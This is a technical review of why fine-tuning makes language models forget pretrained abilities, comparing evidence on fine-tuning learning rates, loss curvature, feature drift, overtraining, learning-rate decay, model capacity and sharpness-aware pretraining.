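These experiments concern pretraining. A fine-tuning run may last only a few hundred steps, which may be too few for sharpness to reach the limit. Still, curvature at the start seems to matter for the choice of learning rate. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA adapters whose starting values gave a larger top eigenvalue generally needed lower learning rates.

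Instability is probably not the main cause of the forgetting in the learning-rate sweeps. A run that diverges should also fail at the new task, but Joshi and colleagues' ToolUse model learned the task as well at 5e-5 as at 1e-5, while forgetting far more. A brief catapult that later settled could produce that result, but so could training that was stable throughout.

### What a change in the weights costs

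The cost depends on the pretraining loss. Let Δ be the total change in the weights during fine-tuning. A second-order expansion estimates the pretraining loss after that change from its slope and curvature at the base checkpoint θ₀:

L(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ L(θ₀) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient of the pretraining loss at the base checkpoint and H is its Hessian. After long pretraining g should be close to zero, so the middle term drops out. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) makes the same simplification for SFT. If ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ, and κ = ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖² is the curvature in its direction, then

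forgetting ≈ ½‖Δ‖²κ

where forgetting means the rise in pretraining loss. With κ = 4, moving a distance of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02, and moving 0.5 raises it by 0.5.

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used this expansion for networks that learn one image task after another. They replaced κ with the sharpness, which κ can't exceed, to get an upper bound on forgetting. In a large network the bound can be far too high, because most directions are nearly flat. If 1% of the squared length of Δ lies along a direction with a curvature of 200, and the rest along directions with a curvature of 2, then κ is about 4 and the bound is about 50 times the estimate that uses κ.

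Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a network on one task and then another, separately varying whether the training settings for each task favoured wide, flat minima. With the flat settings for both tasks, the network forgot little of the first. Dropping them for the second task roughly tripled the forgetting, and dropping them for the first task alone increased it nearly eightfold. The shape of the loss around the starting point for the second task therefore made more difference than how the network learned that task.

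The gradient term can matter for short moves, because it grows in proportion to distance, while the curvature term grows with distance squared. Suppose the pretraining loss slopes down by 0.1 per unit of distance along Δ, and κ is 4. A move of 0.01 then lowers the loss by 0.0008, while a move of 0.5 raises it by 0.45. Gentle fine-tuning could slightly improve earlier abilities in this way. The gradient term may also be larger for a checkpoint already tuned to follow instructions, since that training can move the weights away from the pretraining minimum.

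### How well the formula predicts forgetting

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on language models with 60 million weights. They pretrained the models on 12 to 192 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned them on computer code at learning rates from 1e-6 to 1e-2. For each run, they used the actual change in the weights to calculate the pretraining loss the formula predicts, then compared it with the measured loss.

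The prediction was close at low fine-tuning learning rates but usually too high at high ones. The gap widened as the rate increased and was larger for models with longer pretraining. In these models, the formula therefore gives an estimate for small changes and a rough upper limit for large ones.

The formula probably overestimates the rise in loss because a quadratic keeps getting steeper, while the real loss levels off once most of the model's pretrained abilities are gone. With κ = 4, the formula predicts that a move of 5 raises the loss by 50. A model that assigns equal probability to each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in these models' vocabulary has a loss of only 11.5.

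Tang, Chen and Liu found the opposite error, a loss that rises faster than a quadratic. But they looked at single updates in models that had become very confident on their training data, and that confidence causes the steep rise. Watts and colleagues measured the effect of whole fine-tuning runs on models that were still far from confident, with a pretraining loss of around 3.4.

The formula is more useful for explaining forgetting than for predicting it, because Δ is known only after the run. κ depends on the direction the weights move as well as on the checkpoint, and that direction can change with the fine-tuning data or the learning rate. This may help explain why some runs in Joshi and colleagues' sweep forgot catastrophically and others didn't, even though the weights had moved about as far in both. If the distances were equal, then under the formula only κ could account for the difference,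 but the formula becomes unreliable at high learning rates.

### Two losses, two curvatures

The curvature of the fine-tuning loss limits the learning rate, while the curvature of the pretraining loss determines how much a given move raises that loss. Suppose that, along one direction, the fine-tuning loss has a curvature of 1 and the pretraining loss a curvature of 400. Gradient descent on the fine-tuning loss is stable there at any rate up to 2, and the training curve looks healthy, but a move of 0.1 raises the pretraining loss by 2. If the curvatures are swapped, training becomes unstable above a rate of 0.005, but the same move raises the pretraining loss by only 0.005.

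Kalra and colleagues measured this difference in OLMo-2 7B. They computed one training step from a mixture of mathematics and general web text, then found the smallest learning rate at which that step would raise the loss on each of various other datasets, including the pretraining text. The measurement depends on the pretraining gradient being small but not exactly zero, because at zero any step, however small, would normally raise the pretraining loss. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the limit for the pretraining text was about a tenth of the limit for the other tasks. Adding web text narrowed the gap until, at about 70% web text, the limits were roughly equal. This mixture allowed the highest learning rate that harmed none of the tasks.

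They then trained the model on a billion tokens at different mixtures and learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, generally improved most with little web text and a high learning rate, beyond the point where a step starts to raise the pretraining loss. Scores on MMLU held up best below that point. The best compromise was a learning rate of 3e-5 with 60% web text, which was close to the mixture the single-step measurement had suggested.

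## Why larger steps lose more at the same training loss

A model can lose many of its earlier abilities even when fine-tuning stays below the stability limit and fits the new data well. Models trained at higher learning rates forget more even at the same training loss, where they fit the fine-tuning data equally well, so learning more of the new task does not explain the difference. Larger steps probably change more of the model's internal features for the same amount of progress on the new task.

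### Runs that fit the new data equally well

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations in which people marked the better of two responses. They trained the models to reproduce the better response. Each run kept a constant learning rate after 20 steps of warm-up and ended when the loss on held-out conversations stopped improving or after 30,000 steps. During each run, they recorded the training loss and the average score on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

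Fine-tuning lowered every model's average score. At the same training loss, models trained at higher learning rates scored lower. Results were similar on Tülu 3, another instruction dataset, except that scores dropped quickly at the start of fine-tuning and then stayed almost level.

Rofin and colleagues' experiment may understate the damage, because it tested only multiple choice, and in Joshi and colleagues' sweep multiple-choice scores held up much better than written answers. However, some of the drop from the base checkpoint may come from the question format, because only the fine-tuned models got the questions in a chat format. The format can't explain the gap between learning rates, because it was the same for all the fine-tuned models.

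The constant learning rates could explain part of that gap. A run with large steps keeps bouncing between the walls of the loss valley, which keeps its training loss above the valley floor. To match the loss of a run with smaller steps, it may have to travel further along the valley. Decaying the learning rate would let the run settle, which may be why decay reduced late losses in Ren and colleagues' 16-epoch runs.

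Equal training loss also doesn't guarantee equal skill on new conversations. Rofin and colleagues compared models at equal training loss to study different solutions to the same optimisation problem, and they note that they can't tell from their results which learning rate best balances forgetting against performance on the new task.

### Measuring feature drift

Rofin and colleagues then compared the models' internal representations. A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. These numbers vary much more in some directions than in others. The mean principal angle measures how far fine-tuning has rotated the directions in which they vary most.

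To calculate it at one layer, take the residual-stream values of the base checkpoint over many tokens, subtract their average, and find the k directions in which they vary most. Then do the same for the fine-tuned model. Let the rows of Q₀ be the first set of directions and the rows of Q′ the second. The singular values σ₁ … σₖ of the matrix Q₀Q′ᵀ measure how well the two sets line up, and

mean principal angle = (1/k) Σᵢ arccos σᵢ

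The mean principal angle is zero if the two sets of directions span the same space, and 90 degrees (about 1.57 radians) if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. Suppose the base checkpoint's values vary mainly within a plane, and fine-tuning tilts that plane by 30 degrees. The old and new planes still share the line they were tilted around, so one principal angle is 0 and the other is 30 degrees, which gives a mean of 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians.

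At the same training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles in all four models. The models that had drifted further from their base checkpoints had also forgotten more.

The angle stays at zero if fine-tuning only stretches or rearranges values within the same k directions, even though later layers may no longer be able to use those values properly. Rofin and colleagues therefore checked the angle against a different measure in Gemma 3, using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal values down into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. The distance between the features of the base and fine-tuned models rose almost exactly in step with the mean principal angle, and at matched training loss it was again larger at higher learning rates.

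Rofin and colleagues argue that the extra forgetting can't simply come from larger changes to the weights, because all the runs made the same progress on the training loss. That doesn't quite follow, since two runs can reach the same loss after moving their weights different distances. Joshi and colleagues provide better evidence. Their catastrophic runs had moved their weights about as far as the others, and the loss on the new task didn't distinguish them either. They wanted a warning sign that doesn't require testing earlier abilities. Feature drift is a natural candidate, but they didn't measure it.

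*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that larger learning rates also generally led to both larger internal changes and more forgetting in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When all of CLIP's weights were trained on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it kept 55.0% of its earlier accuracy at the lowest rate and 3.7% at the highest. The study tested only four rates for each combination of dataset and training method, and one of the four main combinations didn't show a steady decline.

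### Drift per unit of progress

In OLMo 1, the mean principal angle rose sharply in the first steps of fine-tuning and then more slowly. Higher learning rates produced larger angles almost immediately, although the training loss fell in much the same way at every rate. To find out why, Rofin and colleagues measured the loss and the angle at points along the straight line between the weights before and after each of the first 100 updates. On average, the angle grew in proportion to the distance along the line, while the loss fell quickly at first and then flattened out.

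Suppose that a step of size α lowers the loss by α − ½α² and adds α to the drift. The first term of the loss reduction comes from the slope and the second from the curvature, which makes the slope shallower as the step gets longer. The drift per unit of loss reduction is then

α / (α − ½α²) = 1 / (1 − ½α)

| Step size α | Loss reduction per step | Drift per unit of loss reduction | Steps needed to lower the loss by 10 |
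|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.05 | 105 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.11 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.33 | 27 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 4 | 27 |

A step of 1.5 lowers the loss by the same amount as a step of 0.5, because it passes the lowest point and the loss starts to rise again, but it causes three times as much drift.

The argument holds whenever the loss curves upwards along the update and the drift grows in proportion to the step, whatever the exact formula. A longer step then always reduces the loss less per unit of distance. The angle measures the difference from the base checkpoint, so its increases at successive steps add up to the total drift, and a run that reaches a given loss in large steps ends up further from that checkpoint. The table assumes that every step starts with the same slope and curvature, which isn't true of a real run, so its numbers show only the direction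 of the effect.

Most of the drift arises early, so the first steps matter most. This fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that stopping early doesn't prevent catastrophic forgetting. The model also assigns the lowest probabilities to the new examples during the early steps. When Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on medical calculations, the share of tokens with a predicted probability below 5% fell rapidly during the first epoch and was close to zero by the second.

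The argument explains why larger steps cause more drift, but not how much ability a given amount of drift destroys. Ren and colleagues' 14B model lost much of its ability to follow instructions within 20 steps and regained it later in the same run. Unless its features also rotated back towards the base checkpoint, the model regained this ability without a reduction in drift.

### A small network that forgets

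Rofin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a diagonal linear network, which is simple enough to analyse mathematically. It multiplies each input xᵢ by two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, and adds up the results:

f(x) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢxᵢ

Each input is a feature, and the product uᵢvᵢ is its strength. The network in the experiment had 100 features. The pretrained network used features 23 to 66, and the new task depended on features 0 to 45, so features 46 to 66 were useful only for the old task.

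There were fewer training examples than features, so many different settings of the weights could fit the new data perfectly. Suppose there is one training example with two features, both equal to 1, and a target of 3. The pretrained network gives the first feature a strength of 0 and the second a strength of 1, so it predicts 1. Raising the first strength to 2 gives the right answer and keeps the second feature. Raising the first to 3 and lowering the second to 0 also gives the right answer, but erases the feature the network had learned in pretraining. The training loss is zero in both cases, so which solution the network reaches depends on the optimiser's path.

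Rofin and colleagues trained the network with mini-batch gradient descent, using small and large steps, until the training loss was close to zero. Large steps left the features that only the old task needed much weaker, while small steps kept the network closer to its pretrained features. At the same learning rate, the run that spent more time in sharp regions of the loss forgot more, so the sharpness of the pretrained checkpoint may also matter.

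Researchers call these two kinds of training lazy and rich. In the lazy regime, the weights change so little that the network behaves almost like a linear model around its starting point and settles on a solution nearby. In the rich regime, also called feature learning, training changes the features themselves and favours solutions that use only a few of them. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) showed in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that large initial weights lead to lazy training and small ones to rich training.

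The learning rate can have the same effect as shrinking the initial weights. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the strength of one feature. The slope is then gv for the weight u and gu for the weight v, and one step of gradient descent gives

u′ = u − ηgv

v′ = v − ηgu

Squaring both and subtracting gives

u′² − v′² = (1 − η²g²)(u² − v²)

The difference u² − v² hardly changes during training when the steps are very small, but larger steps shrink it. If g stays at 1 and the learning rate times the number of steps is held at 1, the difference shrinks by 1% over 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, by 10% over 10 steps at 0.1, and by 44% over 2 steps at 0.5.

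*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) proved that, apart from a small correction, a diagonal linear network trained with large steps ends where it would have ended with tiny steps from smaller initial weights. Large steps therefore push the network towards the rich regime, where it tends to keep only the features the new task needs.

The theorem doesn't fully cover fine-tuning, because it assumes every feature starts with a strength of zero, so there are no pretrained features to lose. The result also depends on random batches. When Even and colleagues computed each gradient from the whole training set, large steps weakened the features the task needed.

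The theory also poorly fits Joshi and colleagues' results on batch size. For random inputs, Even and colleagues found that the effect depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, so cutting the batch from 64 to 16 should have about the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate. But below the rate where catastrophic losses began, Joshi and colleagues found that smaller batches caused no extra forgetting. Language models differ from this small network in many ways, including their use of Adam. Smaller angles at low rates are consistent with lazy training but don't prove it.

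### Two limits on forgetting

Lin and colleagues approached the problem through the model's predictions instead of its features. They treat a training step as moving the model's probability for each token part of the way towards its probability in the new data. If the model gives a token probability q and the new data give it probability p, the updated probability is proportional to

q^(1−λ) · p^λ

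The step size λ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which makes the model match the new data. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the model gives 1% to a token that has 99% in the new data. A step with λ = 0.1 raises its probability to 2.5%, and one with λ = 0.5 raises it to 50%.

Their first theorem compares ways of reaching the same improvement Δ in the loss on the new task. It limits how far the loss on old data can rise:

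forgetting ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

The constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. With k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 1 and Δ = 1, the limit is 0.6 for λ = 0.5, 0.2 for λ = 0.1, and 0.11 for λ = 0.01. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the limit never falls below k₁Δ.

The proof resembles the argument about drift. Each step's guaranteed progress is a term proportional to λ minus a term proportional to λ², and the upper bound on its harm to old abilities is a term proportional to λ plus another proportional to λ². One step with λ = 1 and ten steps with λ = 0.1 have the same total λ, but the squares add up to 1 for the single step and 0.1 for the ten smaller ones. Splitting the same movement into smaller steps therefore increases the guaranteed progress and lowers the upper bound on harm.

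The second theorem starts from the amount of forgetting that engineers are willing to accept. If the loss on old data may rise by at most ε, the largest step that the theory guarantees to be safe satisfies

λ_max ∝ ε / √s

where s is the average number of hard (low-probability) tokens in a training example. Halving ε halves the safe step, while reducing the number of such tokens from 16 to 4 doubles it. This is the limit behind their explanation of why models trained on bare product labels tolerated a higher learning rate. The formula assumes a fixed number of steps. In the full version of the theorem, a run with twice as many steps needs steps about half as large for the same guarantee.

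Both results rest on strong assumptions:

- The update rule above stands in for SFT, and approximates it only when each step changes the model's predictions slightly.
- The model already predicts the old data well.
- Only a small share of tokens in the new data need large changes, and learning them has little effect on the model's other predictions.

The last assumption is close to assuming that forgetting is limited. It's plausible for MedCalc, where Lin and colleagues found that models already gave most tokens a high probability, but less plausible for text in a style the model would never produce itself.

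Even when the assumptions hold, the theorems give only upper limits on forgetting. A run can forget far less than its limit, so a lower limit at smaller steps doesn't prove that the model will forget less. The first limit also becomes less useful as the model fits the new data more closely. Its constants involve dividing by the smallest gap between the model's predictions and the new data during the run, so they grow without bound as that gap approaches zero. Lin and colleagues don't provide a way to convert λ into a learning rate, and they leave open how to choose the best rate in practice.

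### The price of smaller steps

Marek and colleagues fine-tuned small English models on Spanish to the same loss at different learning rates. Lower rates reduced forgetting, but each further reduction helped less, and the number of steps needed rose in inverse proportion to the rate. Lower rates also reduced forgetting when training included replay (mixing in text like the pretraining data).

Lowering the learning rate eventually stops helping because, at low rates, the steps follow an almost smooth path through weight space. Halving the rate then produces nearly the same path with twice as many steps, so the model ends up with nearly the same weights.

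In the table of step sizes, cutting the step from 1.5 to 0.5 reduces the drift by two thirds without increasing the number of steps. But cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 nearly doubles the number of steps and reduces the drift by only about 5%. The term k₁Δ in Lin and colleagues' first theorem similarly implies that smaller steps help only up to a point, since it stays the same however small the steps become.

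Marek and colleagues' models had only 6 million weights, so the rate at which the benefit runs out may be quite different in a large model. A small model can also run out of capacity, and then it has to overwrite something to learn Spanish, whatever the learning rate.

Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest learning rate that doesn't reduce performance on the new task. That rate depends on how long engineers can train. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, Gemma3-4B trained at a rate of 1e-6 reached its best MedCalc score only around the 12th epoch, while many fine-tuning runs last two or three epochs. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* found that the fixed small rate Lin and colleagues recommended severely reduced performance on the new task.

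## How pretraining shapes the checkpoint's sensitivity

Two base checkpoints can forget very different amounts when fine-tuned at the same learning rate. In most experiments, models were more prone to forgetting if they had been pretrained for longer or if the learning rate had fallen towards the end of pretraining. Researchers disagree about why. Some have found ways to pretrain models that forget less, but these methods often make the base model slightly weaker.

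### More pretraining, worse results after fine-tuning

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual assumption that more pretraining makes a better model still holds after fine-tuning. They used OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights and publicly released checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. They fine-tuned six of these checkpoints, ranging from 0.04 trillion to 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, on the Anthropic-HH conversations. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates from 1e-6 to 2e-4 and kept the learning rate that scored best on AlpacaEval, where a larger language model compares each answer with one from a reference model.

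Later checkpoints always scored higher before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, scores rose with pretraining only up to a point and then fell. Springer and colleagues call this decline catastrophic overtraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on about 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a test of school science. It did no better overall than the checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

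The effect depends on the task and the model. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its scores on image tests but lowered some scores on older abilities. A 7-billion-weight OLMo model showed no overtraining with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

All six OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run in which the learning rate fell as training went on, so the later checkpoints had seen more text and trained at lower rates. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. The learning rate decayed to zero by the end of every run.

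### Sensitivity to random noise

They first added random noise to the weights of these models, without fine-tuning them, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting web text. They scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's weights before pretraining, so every checkpoint received the same amount. The same noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer.

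Longer pretraining therefore improved the base model but also increased the damage from the noise. At first the improvement was larger, so the noisy model also got better. Later the damage grew faster than the base model improved, so the noisy model got worse. This turning point came earlier with more noise.

Springer and colleagues show how this can happen in a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its pretraining data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Let σ be the strength of the newest feature, d the number of inputs and γ the size of the noise. Learning the feature removes σ² from the loss, but it also makes the weights larger, and larger weights amplify the noise. In the simplest case, the loss of the noisy network changes by

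2dγ²σ − σ²

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the first term is 0.5σ. Learning a feature of strength 1 then lowers the noisy network's loss by 0.5, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Further pretraining lowers the noisy network's loss until the remaining features are weaker than 0.5, after which each new feature raises it.

Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern as adding noise. The distance the weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on how long the model was pretrained. The models with longer pretraining therefore forgot more after moving about the same distance.

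### When a lower fine-tuning rate helps

Engineers can tune the learning rate separately for each checkpoint. If the best rate for the new task falls quickly as pretraining gets longer, the smaller updates can make up for the checkpoint's greater fragility. If it falls slowly, longer pretraining may still improve performance on the new task while pretrained abilities get worse. If it doesn't fall at all, new-task performance and pretrained abilities both eventually get worse.

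When Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the new task on each dataset, the effects of longer pretraining on their 30-million-weight models varied. On school mathematics, Python code and film reviews, longer pretraining eventually worsened only the prediction of web text. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it worsened both web-text prediction and performance on the new task. On a question-classification dataset, it worsened only performance on the new task, and on one about social situations, it worsened neither. A learning rate below the best one for the new task could delay the damage to web-text prediction, but the model then learned the new task less well.

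### Learning-rate decay as the cause

Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining to learning-rate decay during pretraining. If language models train near the edge of stability, their sharpness stays close to a limit that rises as the learning rate falls. Decay would then let the model move into a sharper region, where a fine-tuning step of the same size does more harm.

One way to estimate a model's sharpness is to add very small random noise to its weights and measure how much its next-token predictions change. In a model with 14 million weights, small enough for sharpness to be calculated exactly, this estimate closely followed the true value. Across checkpoints of five larger models, estimated sharpness rose in every model as the learning rate fell.

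SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B provide the clearest evidence, because their learning rates stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell only in a final phase. Their sharpness was level during the constant phase and rose steeply once decay began. Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM3-3B for 500 steps each. At high fine-tuning rates, forgetting and feature drift both jumped at the point where the pretraining rate had started to fall.

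In OLMo 1, at a fixed fine-tuning rate, single steps from later checkpoints were more likely than steps from earlier ones to overshoot the lowest loss along their path, and they caused more drift relative to their length. Raising the fine-tuning rate had the same two effects. An ordinary learning rate therefore affects a sharp checkpoint much as a high rate affects a less sharp one.

The timing of the jump in SmolLM3-3B doesn't prove that decay caused it. Developers often change the training data mixture when decay begins, which could also affect forgetting. Rofin and colleagues tried to test the cause directly by continuing the model's pretraining for 2,000 steps from a checkpoint at step 3.8 million. One run kept the learning rate constant, and the other lowered it to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sharpness changed in nearly the same way in both runs, and even seemed to fall slightly.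 They suspect that the run was too short or that switching to a different dataset affected the result. Both explanations are plausible, but they acknowledge that their evidence can't establish causation.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares models of the same design, pretrained on the same data with and without learning rate decay. Among the 1-billion-weight models, those trained with decay had two to three times the sharpness, measured as the sum of the curvatures in all directions rather than the largest one.

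### Limited capacity

Marek and colleagues instead suggest that the model runs out of storage capacity. Earlier research estimated that language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights could store at most about 3 megabytes. If pretraining fills that capacity, the model can learn something new only by overwriting something old.

They pretrained two models of this size on English, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing each model's predictions on text it had generated before fine-tuning. The first model learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The second could improve in Spanish only by getting worse at English, and a stronger penalty only reduced the loss in English by limiting the improvement in Spanish.

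Models of the same size trained on mixtures of English and Spanish from the start also failed to predict both languages well, even after very long training. This experiment involved no fine-tuning, so neither a high fine-tuning learning rate nor a sharp starting point can explain the result.

Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones that had reached the same pretraining loss. This may be why Springer and colleagues found overtraining in the 1-billion-weight model but not in the 7-billion-weight one. After 3 trillion tokens, the smaller model had been trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight and the larger one on about 430. But Marek and colleagues inferred capacity from model size and pretraining loss, without measuring how much information the models had stored.

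### What would separate the explanations

Growing sensitivity and growing sharpness are largely the same when changes to the weights are small. Under small random noise, the loss rises on average by half the noise variance times the sum of the curvatures. Rofin and colleagues used a noise test to estimate sharpness. Sensitivity therefore describes what happens to the checkpoint, and decay and limited capacity may explain why it happens.

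Springer and colleagues think sensitivity involves more than sharpness, because large changes to their small models raised the loss well above what the curvature predicted. Watts and colleagues found that the same kind of prediction was usually too high. The two groups used different models and fine-tuning data, which may explain the disagreement.

The learning rate fell to zero in all of Springer and colleagues' own pretraining runs, so decay doesn't easily explain why their models became more fragile with longer pretraining. But the longest runs spent 32 times as many steps at low rates as the shortest, so sharpness had more time to rise.

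Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation either. Marek and colleagues compared models of the same size and pretraining loss. Those pretrained at higher learning rates forgot less English while learning Spanish equally well. If models matched this way have about the same spare capacity, something else made the difference. Random noise also does more damage after longer pretraining, even though it doesn't require the model to store anything new. A full model might still be more fragile if it packs information so tightly that every weight matters.

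To separate the effects of learning-rate decay and pretraining length, one could pretrain a model at a constant learning rate for far longer than usual and fine-tune checkpoints saved along the way. If forgetting stayed level until decay began, decay would be the likely cause. If it rose during the constant phase, the cause would more likely be the length of pretraining or a lack of capacity. SmolLM3-3B seems to fit the first outcome, but a model of that size may never have come close to its capacity.

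Replay could test whether a model lacks capacity, because it should protect old abilities if the model has room for both old and new ones. If the model still forgets with plenty of replay and a low learning rate, it has probably run out of capacity. A small model with very long pretraining and a decayed learning rate may have both too little capacity and a sharp loss landscape, so both could cause forgetting at once.

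### Pretraining towards flatter regions

If sharpness causes forgetting, pretraining that reduces it should help. Watts and colleagues tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small change in the worst direction. Each step of SAM has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient g of the pretraining loss at the current weights θ.
2. Move the weights a short distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
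3. Compute the gradient at this new point.
4. Return to θ and update the weights with the gradient from part 3.

Suppose two valleys have floors at the same height, one with a curvature of 100 and the other with a curvature of 1. Within a distance of ρ = 0.05, the value Watts and colleagues used, the loss rises at most 0.125 above the floor in the narrow valley and 0.00125 in the wide one. The ordinary training loss is the same at both floors, but SAM minimises the highest loss within that distance, so it favours the wide valley. SAM needs two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

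They pretrained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on StarCoder, a collection of computer code. At the same fine-tuning loss, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.1 in the SAM model and 0.5 in a model pretrained with AdamW, a common version of Adam, so SAM reduced forgetting by 80%. The gap widened with longer pretraining.

SAM still led to less forgetting when Watts and colleagues compared models that had reached the same pretraining loss. They made this comparison because the SAM models had a similar or slightly higher pretraining loss before fine-tuning, so SAM might only have slowed pretraining and left the model at an earlier, less fragile stage. The SAM models' pretraining loss also curved less in the direction of fine-tuning, which they identify as the source of the benefit.

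Changing only the pretraining learning rate also helped. Among peak rates from 1e-4 to 3e-3, 3e-4 produced the best base model, but the balance between learning and forgetting kept improving up to the highest rate. Similarly, decaying the rate over the last 20% of pretraining gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying it over the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best balance after fine-tuning on code. The models had the same size and the same amount of pretraining data, so neither can explain the difference.

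Like Springer and colleagues, they found that AdamW models became more fragile with longer pretraining, but some of the added fragility may have come from a lower peak learning rate. They chose the peak rate that gave the best base model for each pretraining length, and it fell from 1e-3 at 12 billion tokens to 3e-4 at 192 billion.

The decay phase seemed to matter most, so they also tried using SAM only in that phase. In a model with 60 million weights, this kept much of the benefit and added only about 10% to pretraining compute. They then took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate, once with AdamW and once with SAM. They measured forgetting as the drop in average score on ten tests and compared the two versions at matched fine-tuning loss.

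| Fine-tuning data | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| MusicPile (music) | None |

The SAM model's average score before fine-tuning was slightly lower, at 42.9 compared with 43.2. For MusicPile, the table follows the paper's conclusion, although the paper's results section describes an improvement on all four datasets. In the smaller models, the gains were among the largest on MusicPile and smallest on Tülu-3. Small models may therefore be a poor guide to which tasks will benefit in larger ones.

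SAM also helped when Watts and colleagues compressed the models by storing each weight in 4 bits, which changes the weights without further training. The average score fell to 38.9 for the AdamW model and 40.6 for the SAM model, and the SAM model's drop was about 40% smaller. About four fifths of the gap between the compressed models came from the mathematics test GSM8K, where the AdamW model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. On most of the other tests, the two compressed models scored within about a point of each other.

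### Pretraining without decay

Yano and colleagues tested pretraining without a decay phase. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights at a peak learning rate of 3e-4, and either kept that rate to the end or lowered it to 10% of the peak or to zero, using three common schedules. They fine-tuned every model on Tülu-3 and chose the best learning rate for each from a range of 5e-7 to 1e-3.

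They repeated the comparison with mid-training, an extra stage on carefully selected data between pretraining and SFT, and with much longer pretraining of the smaller model. The table shows, at each stage, the average test score of the model without decay minus that of the best model with decay.

| Model and training | Before SFT (points) | After SFT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
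| 1B with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The model without decay was worse before SFT and better afterwards in all six comparisons. The differences after SFT are small but consistent in direction, though a difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance. The comparison also favours decay, because it uses only one model without decay but the best of several with it. Among the 1-billion-weight models, sharper ones tended to score lower after SFT (a correlation of −0.71), though this comparison covered only a few schedules.

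These results don't directly measure forgetting. Yano and colleagues used different sets of tests before and after SFT, and the later set included AlpacaEval, which mainly reflects what SFT teaches. Reduced forgetting is one possible reason for the higher scores. Another is that a model pretrained without learning-rate decay hasn't settled in the loss valley when pretraining ends, and SFT at a lower rate lets it settle. SFT would then provide some of the usual benefit of decay, and the model's low score before SFT would understate what it had learned.

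### Why a low rate protects at one stage and harms at another

A low learning rate during fine-tuning reduces forgetting because small steps disturb existing abilities less. But a low rate at the end of pretraining seems to increase forgetting during later fine-tuning. Small steps at the end of pretraining let the model settle into a narrower part of the loss valley, which lowers the pretraining loss but makes later changes to the weights more damaging.

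Whether decay is worthwhile therefore depends on how far fine-tuning will move the weights. Suppose decay lowers the pretraining loss by 0.1 but triples the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, from 2 to 6. By the quadratic estimate of forgetting, a move of 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.03 with decay and 0.01 without it, so the decayed model's loss is still 0.08 lower. A move of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.75 with decay and 0.25 without it, so the decayed model's loss ends up 0.4 higher. The two models have the same loss at a distance of about 0.22. Decay makes sense for a model that people will use unchanged or fine-tune lightly.

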